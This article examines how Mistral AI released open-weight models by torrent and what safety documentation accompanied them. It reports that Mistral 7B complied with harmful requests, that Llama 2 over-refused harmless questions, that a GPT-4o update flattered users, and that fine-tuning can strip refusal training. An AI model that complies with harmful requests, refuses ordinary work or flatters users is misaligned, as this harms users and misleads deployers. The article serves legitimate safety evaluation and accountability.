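# Mistral AI's torrent releases and the safety information in its model documentation, 2023 to 2026

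## What are open weights, magnet links and safety documentation?

Mistral AI is a French developer of large language models, the AI systems that generate text and underlie chatbots. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in 2023. Mistral, on its website, and Fortune (2025) date the founding to April, while École Polytechnique (2023), the engineering school where Mensch and Lample studied, dates it to February. Mensch had spent nearly three years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the other two had been researchers at Meta. The company raised $105 million at its launch and another $385 million that December. Between the two rounds, on 27 September 2023, it released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a download link on Twitter with almost no explanation.

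Over the next three years Mistral added web pages, technical reports and moderation tools, and eventually published refusal rates. To judge how useful those additions are, it helps to know what a developer hands over when it releases a model, and what it could have said about the model at the same time.

### Weights, and what a developer gives up by releasing them

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Mistral 7B has about seven billion weights of two bytes each, which accounts for the 14.5 GB download size given in *Link drop is all you need*, a newsletter post from late 2023.

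Developers usually train language models in two stages. The first produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since both are plausible continuations. The second stage trains the base model on requests and good replies, which turns it into an instruct model that follows instructions. Developers who train a model to refuse harmful requests normally do so in this second stage. It therefore makes little sense to ask how well a base model refuses, and how well an instruct model refuses depends on choices that the developer may not disclose.

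A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers' software send requests through an API (application programming interface), or it can let anyone download them, which makes the model open-weight. People often call such models "open source", but most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

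Releasing a model's weights limits what the developer can do about safety afterwards. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards and shut the model down. None of these measures works on a copy that someone else has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from one site more than three million times a month.

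A hosted model often has a separate program that filters requests and replies, and users who run the model themselves can also leave that program out. Refusal training is only slightly harder to remove, even though it is part of the weights, because anyone with the file can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen such training steps have consistently undone even the best safety training, and that the most resistant methods withstood only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Thousands of modified text models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation.

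None of this makes an API safe in itself, since users also get around hosted models' refusals with clever prompts. And the same access that lets a stranger strip out safeguards lets a researcher inspect the model, check the developer's claims and run it where data must stay on site. A release can also pass through stages between closed and open. Tse and colleagues, in Z.AI's account of its own release, report that vetted security partners tested the GLM-5.3 model first, API access followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. That last step cannot be reversed, whereas a developer can always open a closed model later.

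### How a magnet link works

Mistral posted magnet links, which contain a fingerprint of a file rather than its address. The user's torrent program uses the fingerprint to find someone who has a copy. An ordinary web link gives the address of a server that holds the file.

To create the fingerprint, the program used by the first person to share the file cuts it into pieces and runs each piece through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the data produces a quite different string. The program writes the hashes of all the pieces into a small index, together with the file names and sizes, and then hashes the index. The result is the info-hash, a string of 40 characters in the original format. *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008), the specification for magnet links, makes the info-hash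 the only mandatory part of a link. The display name and the address of a tracker, a server that keeps a list of who holds the file, are optional.

A user who opens the link sets off this sequence:

1. The torrent program looks for peers, meaning other computers that are sharing the file. If the link names a tracker, the program gets a list from there. If not, it turns to a directory spread over the users' own machines, which Loewenstern and Norberg (2008), in *DHT Protocol*, describe. Every participating machine has a random identifier of the same length as an info-hash, and the contact details for a file sit on the machines whose identifiers lie closest to its fingerprint. The program queries the closest machines it knows, learns of closer ones from them, and repeats this until it can get no closer. It then adds its own contact details to the directory, so that later users can find it in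 turn.
2. From the peers it fetches the index, in blocks of 16 kilobytes, and hashes it. If the result differs from the info-hash in the link, the index is wrong or forged and the program rejects it.
3. It downloads the pieces, often from many peers at once, and checks each against its hash in the index. A piece that fails the check has to come from someone else. Meanwhile the program passes on the pieces it already has, since in the design that Cohen (2008), in *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification*, sets out, downloaders upload to each other.

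Once a few people have the complete file, the link keeps working even if the original poster switches off its machine. The developer therefore cannot recall the model, because downloads don't depend on its own server and deleting the tweet doesn't remove the copies. It also cannot put a corrected version behind the old link, because a corrected file has a different fingerprint and needs a new link. People who downloaded the first version keep it unless they choose to replace it.

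The checks in steps 2 and 3 ensure that the user receives exactly the file that the poster shared, but they don't test what the file does. A magnet link can include a name and a few addresses, but any explanation of the file has to be inside the download or on a separate page.

### Would an ordinary download page have been safer?

Most developers distribute open weights through Hugging Face, a website that gives each model its own page with space for documentation. A developer can delete the page, but this does not remove copies that other people have already made. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, which the hosting company OctoAI described as a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, one of Mistral's open-weight models. They withdrew it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that Microsoft required. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted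 Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. A post on Hugging Face at the time said that the model's author had also made earlier models and datasets private, which would break demonstrations that depended on them.

In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model that Mistral had not meant to publish appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps trace a file to its source but does not stop anyone from using it. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution," but did not demand the copy's removal.

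The torrent differs slightly from a hosted page. A page can count downloads and require users to request access, and taking it down at least slows the spread. Tse and colleagues see hosting platforms as the main place where any control over open-weight models remains. But the release of Mistral 7B would have been just as irreversible after its first day on Hugging Face. Posting only a link mostly meant going without a page, which is where people are customarily told what they are downloading.

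### Model cards, technical reports and system cards

The usual document on such a page is a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the format in 2019 as a short account of what a model is for, how it performs and where it fails. Hugging Face later built it into its platform as a text file stored beside the weights. A technical report is a longer paper in which the developer explains how it built the model and how the model scores on tests. It may or may not discuss harm. A system card covers a whole product, including the filters, tools and instructions around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, not from the model alone. A bare set of weights has no finished product to describe, because each deployer (the person or company that puts the model to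 use) builds a different one.

The names don't reliably indicate the contents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards and found 947 different section titles, 97 of them for usage information alone. About 65% of the 100 cards addressed safety evaluation, often superficially, while more than 90% covered the architecture.

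*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card and 376 had some safety-specific content, but only 106 came with an acceptable use policy, which states what users may not do with the model. A model's popularity did not predict how much its card contained. Some of Mistral's models were sparsely documented, and others more fully. Because the study counted keywords, it could detect whether a card mentioned a subject but not whether it said anything useful about it. The paper criticises many safety sections for only warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without supporting the warning with a test that a reader could repeat.

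### The documentation checklist

Since a document's title settles so little, a comparison of releases has to go by content. Eight kinds of information make up the documentation checklist for Mistral's models, wherever the company published them:

1. Intended use and limits: what the developer built the model for, what it advises against, and where it expects failures.
2. Whether the developer trained the model to refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines refusal as returning a non-informative response, and separates a model before such safety measures, which refuses nothing, from the same model after them. A deployer needs to know which of the two is in the download.
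3. Refusal results. The basic figure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. It means little unless the developer also identifies the requests.
4. Bias and toxicity results: whether the model treats groups of people differently, and how often it produces abusive text.
5. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A high refusal rate is no substitute here, because a model that declines to explain something may still know it, and fine-tuning can bring the knowledge out. Tests on open weights should therefore include a version with the refusals trained away. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.
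6. Red-teaming and outside testing. Red-teaming means deliberate attempts to make the model behave harmfully. It matters who made them, with what access, and what they found.
7. Safeguards supplied with the model, for instance a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not allowed. Anyone can switch it off, but Tse and colleagues still think it worth supplying, since it prevents accidents and gives honest deployers a starting point.
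8. The reasons for judging the release acceptable. This is the argument that leads from the test results to the decision to publish. One common form of it weighs marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Most of these items have a counterpart in Mamirov and colleagues' scoring table, which counts safety evaluation and critical risks most heavily. The eighth has no counterpart there, but it belongs on a list for open weights because the developer makes the release decision only once and because, without this item, readers who see test scores cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

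A gap in the checklist shows that the developer did not disclose something, but the developer may still have done it. Casper and colleagues give the same caution about their own survey of ten widely downloaded language models, none of them Mistral's. Six of the ten developers reported filtering or curating training data for safety, and none reported training the model to resist tampering. The lack of reports could mean that developers do not use these methods, that they use them without writing about it, or that no method works well enough yet, and outsiders cannot tell which. WizardLM 2 is a rare case in which the public knows that a test was missing, because the developers admitted it.

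## What did Mistral publish with its torrents?

On 27 September 2023 Mistral posted the magnet link for Mistral 7B on Twitter and published a web page about the model by the end of the day. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* dates the link to Tuesday the 26th, probably because of time zones. According to Analytics India Magazine, the link came before the GitHub release. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI releases open-source language model with 7B parameters* (2023) reported the same day that the model was on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use.

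In between, people had only the files to work from. One of them posted a copy on Hugging Face, *mistral-7B-v0.1*, with a page of notes. The uploader listed the model's configuration values, guessed that it had been trained on up to eight trillion tokens (word fragments), and suggested running it with Meta's code for Llama 2, since it was "probably something like" that. One configuration value was a "sliding window" of 4,096. Mistral AI's page *Mistral 7B* (2023) explained that each layer of the model uses only the previous 4,096 tokens, which reduces the computation needed for long texts.

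The same page contained benchmark scores against Llama 2 and introduced an instruct version, which Mistral had trained on public datasets as a quick demonstration. At first the page contained nothing about harm. In a companion post that day, quoted by 404 Media, Mistral argued that open models guard against misuse because public institutions and companies can audit them for flaws. This argument was about open models in general and gave deployers no information about how Mistral 7B behaved. Mistral added to the page that the instruct model had no moderation mechanism only after a safety researcher had posted examples of its answers.

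### Mixtral 8x7B, from the link to the blog post

Mistral posted its second link at 15:44 UTC on 8 December 2023. The time comes from the post's identification number, which contains a timestamp and is preserved in the notice on an early Hugging Face copy of the model. The post contained only the link, which included the display name "mixtral-8x7b-32kseqlen". A knowledgeable reader could guess from the name that the model combined eight parts of about seven billion weights each and could take in about 32,000 tokens at once.

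VentureBeat (2023) ran a story that day with screenshots timestamped from 1.14 pm. If the reporter was on the US East Coast, that was about two and a half hours after the post. The 87 GB download takes about two hours at 100 megabits per second, so someone with that connection could only just have finished it by then.

The download contained the weights in one large file and the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments that the model reads. A text file named RELEASE held a checksum that people could use to confirm their copy was complete. The weights file was 87 GB, which at two bytes per weight meant the model had fewer than 50 billion weights. Eight separate models of seven billion weights each would take up more than 100 GB, so the eight parts had to share some of their weights.

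Outsiders soon identified the general design. VentureBeat quoted a Reddit post that described a mixture of experts using only two of its eight experts for each token. In this design, each layer contains several alternative groups of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses which ones process the token. The experts share the rest of the layer, which accounts for the missing gigabytes. The post also called the model a "scaled-down GPT-4", but that comparison relied on leaked claims about GPT-4, which nobody could check against Mistral's files.

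Running the model was harder, because Mistral had supplied no code for it. The German group DiscoResearch uploaded its own version, *mixtral-7b-8expert* (2023), to Hugging Face on the day the link appeared. Other developers wrote a toolkit, *MixtralKit*, whose Hugging Face page directs users to an unofficial copy of the weights and states clearly that the code doesn't come from Mistral. In these developers' benchmarks, Mixtral scored 71.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects, and Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest Llama 2 model, scored 69.7%.

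The sample outputs on the toolkit's page are typical of a base model. Asked "Who are you?", the model replied that it was a designer and theorist who lectured at the University of Malta. Given a short list of wrong sums, it added a few more and then started writing a computer program. Mixtral existed only as a base model for the first three days, so there was no refusal training to disclose. But Mistral had not told anyone that the model lacked refusal training, and people had to find out by trying it. They also had no information about the training data or the languages covered, and no licence setting out what they could do with the files.

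On Monday 11 December Mistral filled most of these gaps. It uploaded the model to its Hugging Face page and published a blog post. It also sent changes to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, so that people no longer needed homemade code. According to Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), the model has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them for each token. The training data came from the open web, the licence was Apache 2.0, and the model handled five European languages. Mistral released an instruct version the same day.

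The safety information in the post included results from two bias tests, which Mistral ran on the base model to find flaws that later training could correct. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups, often without giving enough information to answer them, so a model that relies on stereotypes will choose the stereotyped person. BOLD supplies the opening of a sentence about, for example, a profession or a religion and measures how positive or negative the model's continuation is. Mistral reported that its model showed less bias than Llama 2 on BBQ and more positive sentiment on BOLD, with similar variances within each category.

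The BOLD result is weak evidence about bias because a model can write more positively about every group and still treat some worse than others. The similar variances suggest that those differences had not shrunk much. Mistral also published no bias results for the instruct model, the version most deployers would give users.

The other was a note about moderation. Mistral wrote that developers could prompt Mixtral, or train it further, to "ban some outputs", and that without such a prompt "the model will just follow whatever instructions are given". This answers the second question on the documentation checklist, whether the developer trained the model to refuse. The prompt or further training is a safeguard of sorts, but each deployer has to add it. Mistral linked to an example prompt but gave no figure for how many harmful requests it would stop.

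For its story on the blog post, VentureBeat (2023) asked a public demonstration of the model on Hugging Face for instructions on making napalm, and the model refused. This need not contradict Mistral's warning, because the demonstration may have included a moderating prompt, or the model may have learned some refusals from the examples in its instruct training. One request is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

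### How people received the bare links

Many engineers loved this way of releasing models. VentureBeat's first story quoted Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, who wrote that Mistral's brand was becoming one of his favourites in AI. A commentator quoted in Gizmodo's *Buzzy Startup Just Dumps AI Model That Beats GPT-3.5 Into a Torrent* described the appeal as "No blog, no sizzle, no description" and thought Mistral knew its audience of engineers very well.

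The timing helped Mistral. Google had announced its Gemini models that same week with polished demonstration videos, and critics accused it of editing and staging one of them to make the model look more capable. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, contrasted Mistral's link with "an over-rehearsed professional release video talking about a revolution in AI". Engineers who had the Mixtral weights could test the model themselves that evening instead of relying on a video. This advantage applies mainly to judging performance. A few hours with a model are enough to find out whether it writes good code, but testing it for bias between groups or for dangerous knowledge takes prepared test sets and often specialists.

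Some commentators saw Mistral's silence as a way to attract attention. Jay Scambler, an advocate of open-source AI, told VentureBeat that the release was unusual and had generated a lot of buzz, "which I think is the point". The programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on language models, called it "a neat marketing trick" in *Mixtral of experts* (Willison, 2023).

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, wrote on X that the model seemed to have "no safety guardrails". VentureBeat concluded that users who disliked OpenAI's content rules now had a model of comparable quality without them, and that regulators might have a problem. Mollick's observation matches what Mistral wrote that day about the unprompted model.

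For some users, the lack of guardrails was part of the attraction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, had already described this with Mistral 7B in *Import AI 342* (Clark, 2023). He found no apparent attempt to shape the model for safety, and mentioned reports on Twitter that it would readily write racial slurs or give directions for suicide. He added that people found it far more helpful than Llama 2, which Meta had shipped with more safety training, and that safety measures can therefore look "more like a tax than a benefit". He called the evidence for its helpfulness anecdotal, and the reports of harmful output were anecdotal too.

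### The later links, and the last one

Mistral posted the link for Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024. By then this was the company's "standard operating procedure" (Willison, 2024, *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*). The file was 281 GB, and people again had to start by guessing about the model. Willison knew the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once, only from rumours. The Decoder reported early users' estimate that running the model took 258 GB of graphics memory, while Mistral's later documentation, *Model weights*, gives 300 GB. Because the link came without an announcement or licence, at least one forum user thought it looked like a leak. Mistral published its blog post a week later.

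Pixtral 12B, Mistral's first model to read images as well as text, followed on 11 September 2024. The tweet was again an unlabelled link, and Willison's *Pixtral 12B* (2024) found an unofficial copy on Hugging Face more useful. More information was available this time, however. Mistral announced the model at an event in San Francisco that day, and the release notes for one of its code libraries included some technical details. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's head of developer relations had promised access through the company's chatbot soon. Mistral AI published *Announcing Pixtral 12B* (2024) six days after the link. That page now opens with a notice that Mistral no longer maintains the model, but people who have only the torrent files will not see it.

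Pixtral 12B is the last release with a confirmed magnet link. Mistral AI lists four more open-weight models from between September and November 2024, including Ministral 8B and Pixtral Large. On 30 January 2025 the company launched Mistral Small 3 with a blog post, API access and copies on Hugging Face and several other platforms. Willison, in *Mistral Small 3* (2025), noted that the model was ready in time for the announcement on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Neither he nor The Decoder, in *New Mistral Small 3 does more with less under Apache license*, mentions a torrent. Mistral may still have posted a magnet link, but nobody would have depended on it for information.

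| Release | Date of link | Download | Licence | Blog post | Paper | Safety information on day one | Safety information in the first blog post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 Sept 2023 | 14.5 GB | Apache 2.0 | Same day | After about 2 weeks | None | None at first; a remark on missing moderation added later |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 Dec 2023 | 87 GB | Apache 2.0, stated after 3 days | After 3 days | After a month | None | Two bias tests of the base model; advice on prompting; warning that the model otherwise follows any instruction |
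| Mixtral 8x22B | 10 April 2024 | 281 GB | Apache 2.0 | After 7 days | None known | None | Not confirmed |
| Pixtral 12B | 11 Sept 2024 | 25 GB | Apache 2.0 | After 6 days | After about 4 weeks | None with the link | Not confirmed |
| Mistral Small 3 | 30 Jan 2025 (magnet link not confirmed) | About 48 GB in full; 14 GB compressed | Apache 2.0 | Same day | None known | Intended uses only | Intended uses only |

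### Late documentation and missing documentation

Mistral published a blog post within a week of posting each bare torrent link, so developers who wanted to know a model's size, licence or benchmark scores had a short wait. The delay still had a drawback, because people began running and copying the models at once. Anyone who downloaded Mixtral on the Friday would have had to come back on the Monday to learn that it needed a moderating prompt.

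The documentation that followed a torrent did not always include safety information. Mistral 7B's web page appeared within hours but did not mention harm until outsiders complained. Mistral published no documentation for Mixtral 8x7B for three days, then released bias results and a plain warning.

The launch of Mistral Small 3 shows most clearly that late documentation and missing safety information are separate problems, because the documentation was not delayed. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025) reported benchmark results and a comparison in which an outside firm's evaluators chose the anonymous answers they preferred to more than a thousand prompts. The evaluators were not looking for harmful answers. Mistral recommended the model as a base for specialist versions in legal advice and medical diagnostics, and wrote that healthcare providers were evaluating it for "customer triaging".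 It gave no refusal rate, bias result or test of dangerous capabilities, and no advice on where the model should not be used.

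## What did critics find in Mistral 7B, and what did Mistral add in reply?

Paul Röttger, the safety researcher at Bocconi University who posted Mistral 7B's harmful answers, had recently criticised Meta for releasing a model that refused harmless questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The largest Llama 2 chat model, used with Meta's original safety instructions, refused 38% of them outright and another 21.6% in part. Meta dropped those instructions after this and other criticism.

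A model that answers every question would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. The test set therefore also has 200 harmful questions that most applications should refuse, many of them made by changing a word or two in a harmless question. Mistral 7B's instruct model answered most of the harmful questions.

### The answers and the complaint

Röttger tweeted about the answers and compiled a list of 178 questions with the model's replies. 404 Media covered the list in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* in the week of the release and ran its own tests. The model argued for ethnic cleansing and racial discrimination, and it gave practical instructions for suicide, murder and making an illegal drug. It was also inconsistent, explaining how to attack a woman in the street but referring a user who asked about beating his wife to a therapist.

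404 Media attributed the answers to Mistral-7B-v0.1, the base model in the torrent. Röttger and colleagues say the answers they sent to Mistral came from the instruct model. The difference matters because people generally don't expect a base model to refuse requests, whereas Mistral had chosen the examples used to train the instruct model.

Röttger told 404 Media in an email that his biggest issue was that safety "was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He said Mistral had either run no safety tests or decided not to release them, and that if it meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. He thought a well-funded company releasing a model that many people were likely to use had a responsibility to be open about its safety, or lack of it. He thought this applied especially to Mistral because it was presenting the model as an alternative to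 Llama 2, where safety had been a key design principle.

A plain warning would have met part of Röttger's complaint and published test results the rest, so he was not demanding that Mistral train the model to refuse. "Not even mentioned" is slightly too strong, since Mistral had argued in its companion post that open models protect against misuse, but Mistral had not said how this particular model behaved.

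### The note on the release page

404 Media found that Mistral added a three-sentence note to the release page at some point after Röttger's tweet. In it, Mistral describes the instruct model as a quick demonstration, says that it "does not have any moderation mechanism", and invites the community to help make the model "finely respect guardrails". An undated archived copy of the page lacks both the note and the section on chat training that now contains it. 404 Media's article already quotes the note, and Slashdot's *$260 Million AI Startup Releases 'Unmoderated' Chatbot Via Torrent* linked to that article in the same week, so Mistral made the change within days.

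Mistral put the same note on the instruct model's Hugging Face page, *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1*. The base model has its own version in *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1*, which says it has no moderation mechanisms because it is a pretrained base model.

Röttger and colleagues write that they shared the unsafe answers with Mistral's team, who added the note shortly afterwards. The order of events fits this, but it is the critics' own account, and Mistral did not immediately respond to 404 Media. Röttger and colleagues also write that Mistral called the model intentionally unmoderated in the note. The word "intentionally" isn't in the note, and the invitation to the community reads more like an admission that the work was unfinished. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, settled the question of intent at a conference a week after the release, saying "It was not a mistake," according to Sifted's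 *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023).

The note answers the checklist's question about refusal training but gives no figures, and a deployer could misread it to mean that the model never refuses. On the 200 harmful questions in XSTest, the model refused 23.5% outright and 12.5% in part, and complied fully with the remaining 64%. It probably learned to refuse from the public datasets used in its instruct training.

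### The guardrail prompt

About two weeks after the release, Mistral published a paper on the model with a section on guardrails. The section mainly proposes a system prompt, which is text that an application places before the user's message, without changing the model's weights. Mistral's four-sentence prompt includes an instruction to "avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". According to Röttger and colleagues, Mistral created the prompt after they had shared the unsafe answers. Mistral's paper compares the prompt with Meta's work on Llama 2 but doesn't mention the criticism.

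Mistral AI tested the instruct model with this prompt on 175 unsafe requests and reported that it declined all of them. To measure the prompt's effect on answer quality, it used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions out of ten. The average over ten runs was 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's prompt and 6.38 with the one Meta had written for Llama 2. A loss of 0.26 points is small, but it reverses a comparison that Mistral had used to promote the model. Mistral 7B scores higher than the chat version of Llama 2 13B (officially 6.65) without the prompt, but slightly lower with it.

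The paper gives no refusal rate for the same 175 requests without the prompt, so readers cannot tell how much the prompt contributed. It doesn't list the requests either. In its documentation, Mistral offered the model's answers "on demand", because some of the text might be upsetting. In a Hugging Face discussion post titled *On-demand answers available?*, Quetzalcoatl-homotopy asked what "on demand" meant and how to get a sample.

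XSTest offers a partial check, because Röttger and colleagues ran the instruct model with the same prompt on their own questions. With the prompt, the model fully refused 87.5% of harmful questions, up from 23.5% without it, and partially refused another 9%. It still complied fully with seven of the 200 questions, giving instructions for theft and fraud and arguing for discrimination against transgender and disabled people, though it refused near-identical questions about non-binary and Romani people. Zero failures in 175 attempts is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%, which is below the 3.5% found in XSTest. The gap may come from harder questions, stricter marking or partly chance.

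The prompt also made the model refuse more harmless questions. It refused four of the 250 in full or in part without the prompt, and 47 with it. MT-Bench was unlikely to reveal this, because its questions aren't designed to sound dangerous. Mistral's paper discusses the problem but gives only one example, a question about killing a Linux process, which Mistral 7B answered when given Mistral's prompt and Llama 2 refused when given Meta's.

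All these results come from tests with the prompt in place. Someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers can leave the prompt out, without the fine-tuning needed to remove trained refusals. Mistral presented the prompt as a way to "optionally enforce" limits in public-facing applications, and testing with it is reasonable for that purpose, but the results don't cover misuse by people who run the model themselves. Mistral AI retired the model from its own service on 30 March 2025 but still links to the weights.

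### A comparison with other open models

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SimpleSafetyTests*, compared Mistral 7B with other models on the same requests. Röttger is a co-author, so this is a second test by partly the same people, but the requests are public and anyone can repeat it. The set has 100 short English requests that almost any application should refuse. They cover five areas, with 20 requests in each:

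- suicide, self-harm and eating disorders
- physical harm
- illegal items
- scams and fraud
- child abuse

Half of the prompts are questions and half are instructions. The researchers gave the prompts to 15 models, 11 of them open, and tested every model first without a system prompt and then with Mistral's guardrail prompt. Three trained annotators judged each of the 3,000 responses, and all three agreed on 92% of them.

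Without the prompt, 49% of Mistral 7B's responses were unsafe (one sentence in the paper gives 46%). The share ranged from 35% for child abuse to 65% for scams and fraud. With the prompt, the overall share fell to 10%.

| Open model | Unsafe responses, no system prompt | Unsafe responses, Mistral's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon 40B | 1% | 0% |
| Zephyr-β 7B | 36% | 17% |
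| Mistral 7B | 49% | 10% |
| Wizard-Mega 13B | 50% | 15% |
| Dolly v2 12B | 69% | 73% |

The researchers also tested the other five open models without the prompt. Zephyr-α gave 9% unsafe responses, StableLM 23%, Vicuna 24%, Flan-T5 37% and Open Assistant 60%. Mistral 7B was therefore among the less safe open models of the time, but not exceptional. Wizard-Mega did about as badly as Mistral 7B, and its makers had deliberately deleted refusals from its training examples.

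The prompt helped Mistral 7B far more than most models. The average improvement among the open models was 12 percentage points, and Dolly became slightly worse. Vidgen and colleagues found Mistral's large gain unsurprising because Mistral had written the prompt for this model. Even so, 10% is far from the result in Mistral's paper. The set-up may explain part of the difference. To treat all models alike, the researchers typed the labels "SYSTEM PROMPT" and "USER" into the text, and a model may follow a system prompt less reliably in an unfamiliar format.

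A low score on this test is also weaker evidence than a high one, because the requests are blunt and the researchers did not try to trick the models. A model that fails the test would probably also fail against a more skilful user, but one that passes might still fail against that user.

### The model as its own moderator

Mistral's paper also proposes using the instruct model as a moderation classifier, a method it calls self-reflection. Given a separate prompt, the model labels a user's message, or its own answer, as acceptable or as belonging to one of three groups: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified advice in fields such as law or medicine. Developers can then choose which groups to block.

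Mistral tested the classifier on a balanced set of ordinary and adversarial prompts that the company had put together itself. Counting acceptable prompts as the positives, the classifier reached a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6%, so 99.4% of the prompts it passed as acceptable were acceptable, and it passed 95.6% of all the acceptable ones. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, it would let through about 6 adversarial prompts and wrongly flag 44 ordinary ones.

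In a real product, ordinary messages greatly outnumber harmful ones. If 100 messages in 10,000 were harmful and the same error rates held, the classifier would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 436 harmless messages, so more than four out of five flags would be false alarms. A deployer might accept this if a flag only triggered a second check, but probably not if it blocked the user.

Vidgen and colleagues got much worse results than Mistral had when they used its moderation prompt to judge their 3,000 responses. The prompt was right on 75% of the unsafe responses but only 38% of the safe ones, or 45% overall, compared with 89% overall for GPT-4 with a simple prompt. But the task was different from Mistral's. Many of the safe responses were refusals of appalling requests, and a classifier that reads the request and reply together can easily flag a safe reply because of the request.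 When given only the 100 requests, Mistral's prompt flagged 89, while Meta's purpose-built LlamaGuard flagged 66. The set had no harmless requests, so this result gives little evidence about false alarms. Mistral did not release a classifier trained for moderation until 13 months after the Mistral 7B paper, when it published *Mistral Moderation API* (2024).

### Do the replies to the criticism hold up?

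Mensch's main defence was that the safest approach is to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer. The two Zephyr models give some support to the idea that a base model can become almost anything. Hugging Face trained both from Mistral 7B on the same datasets, changing only details such as the number of passes over the data, and was not aiming for safety with either. One gave 9% unsafe responses and the other 36%. The base model therefore doesn't determine how models tuned from it behave, which also means that developers who fine-tune it cannot predict the result and have to test for it. Röttger's examples, however, came from the instruct model, which Mistral had already tuned.

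According to 404 Media, advocates of open-source AI also replied that the model only repeats what is already on the internet. 404 Media accepts this, and other evidence supports it. Dolly and Open Assistant were already available and did worse in SimpleSafetyTests, and Mistral wrote in its own paper that a model this small can store only limited knowledge. The marginal risk of the release may well have been low for questions about drugs or weapons, though nobody in the dispute measured what people could do with the model that they couldn't do with a search engine. The argument is much weaker for suicide or domestic violence, because whether a reply gives a person in crisis a method or an offer of help matters more than whether the method is published somewhere. When 404 Media typed a question about killing one's wife into Google, the first result was a domestic violence hotline, while Mistral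 7B suggested methods.

Mensch also argued that application developers are responsible for safety. He compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which can be used to write malware as well as ordinary software. There is a good case for letting developers set the rules, since a tool for crime novelists and a homework helper for children need different ones. But writing malware in a programming language takes knowledge, whereas Mistral 7B writes the answer for the user. And when people run the model on their own computers, there is no application developer to set rules.

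Mensch accepted that companies like his should give developers the tools to add guardrails, and the prompt and the classifier followed within about a week. Deployers can take on the responsibility he assigned them only if they know what is missing, but a company that downloaded the instruct model on its first day had no warning from Mistral that it needed to add anything.

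## What do the technical reports from Mixtral to Magistral and after say about safety?

Mistral's paper on Mistral 7B had a section on guardrails, with test results for its safety prompt. Mistral described its later models in more detail, but it included no such section in these five papers:

- Mistral AI's January 2024 paper on Mixtral 8x7B, the mixture-of-experts model it had released by torrent a month earlier.
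- *Pixtral 12B* (Agrawal, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), on its first model that reads images.
- *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), on its first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.
- *Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025), on models that listen to recordings and answer questions about them.
- *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), on nine small models for devices with limited memory.

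Mistral has published other papers too, such as *Voxtral TTS* (Bounhar, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026), so these five are not a complete set.

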